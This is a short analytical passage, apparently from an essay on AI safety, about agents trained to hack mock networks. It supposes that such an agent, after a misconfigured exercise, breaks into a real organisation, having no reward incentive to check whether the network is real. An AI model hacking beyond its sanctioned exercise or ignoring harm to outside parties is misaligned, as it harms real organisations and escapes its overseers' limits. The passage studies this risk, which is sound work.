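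This argument is about agents far more capable than today's, and nobody has tested it. It also assumes that the agent looks for the truth. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of the networks an agent encounters are mock-ups, and it notices a detail that is ten times as likely on a real network. Then the probability that the network is real is 10/(10 + 999), or about 1%. As with the rarely covered lens, the agent may have little reason to investigate further.

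If someone misconfigures an exercise, an agent trained in mock networks might break into a real organisation. The break-in alone wouldn't show whether the agent knew the organisation was real. An agent that didn't know would need a better way to tell real networks from mock ones, while one that knew and carried on would need a different goal. Training in mock networks may provide neither. If the reward depends only on the state of the mock network, harming an outside organisation doesn't reduce it, so the agent has no incentive to find out whether it has left the exercise.
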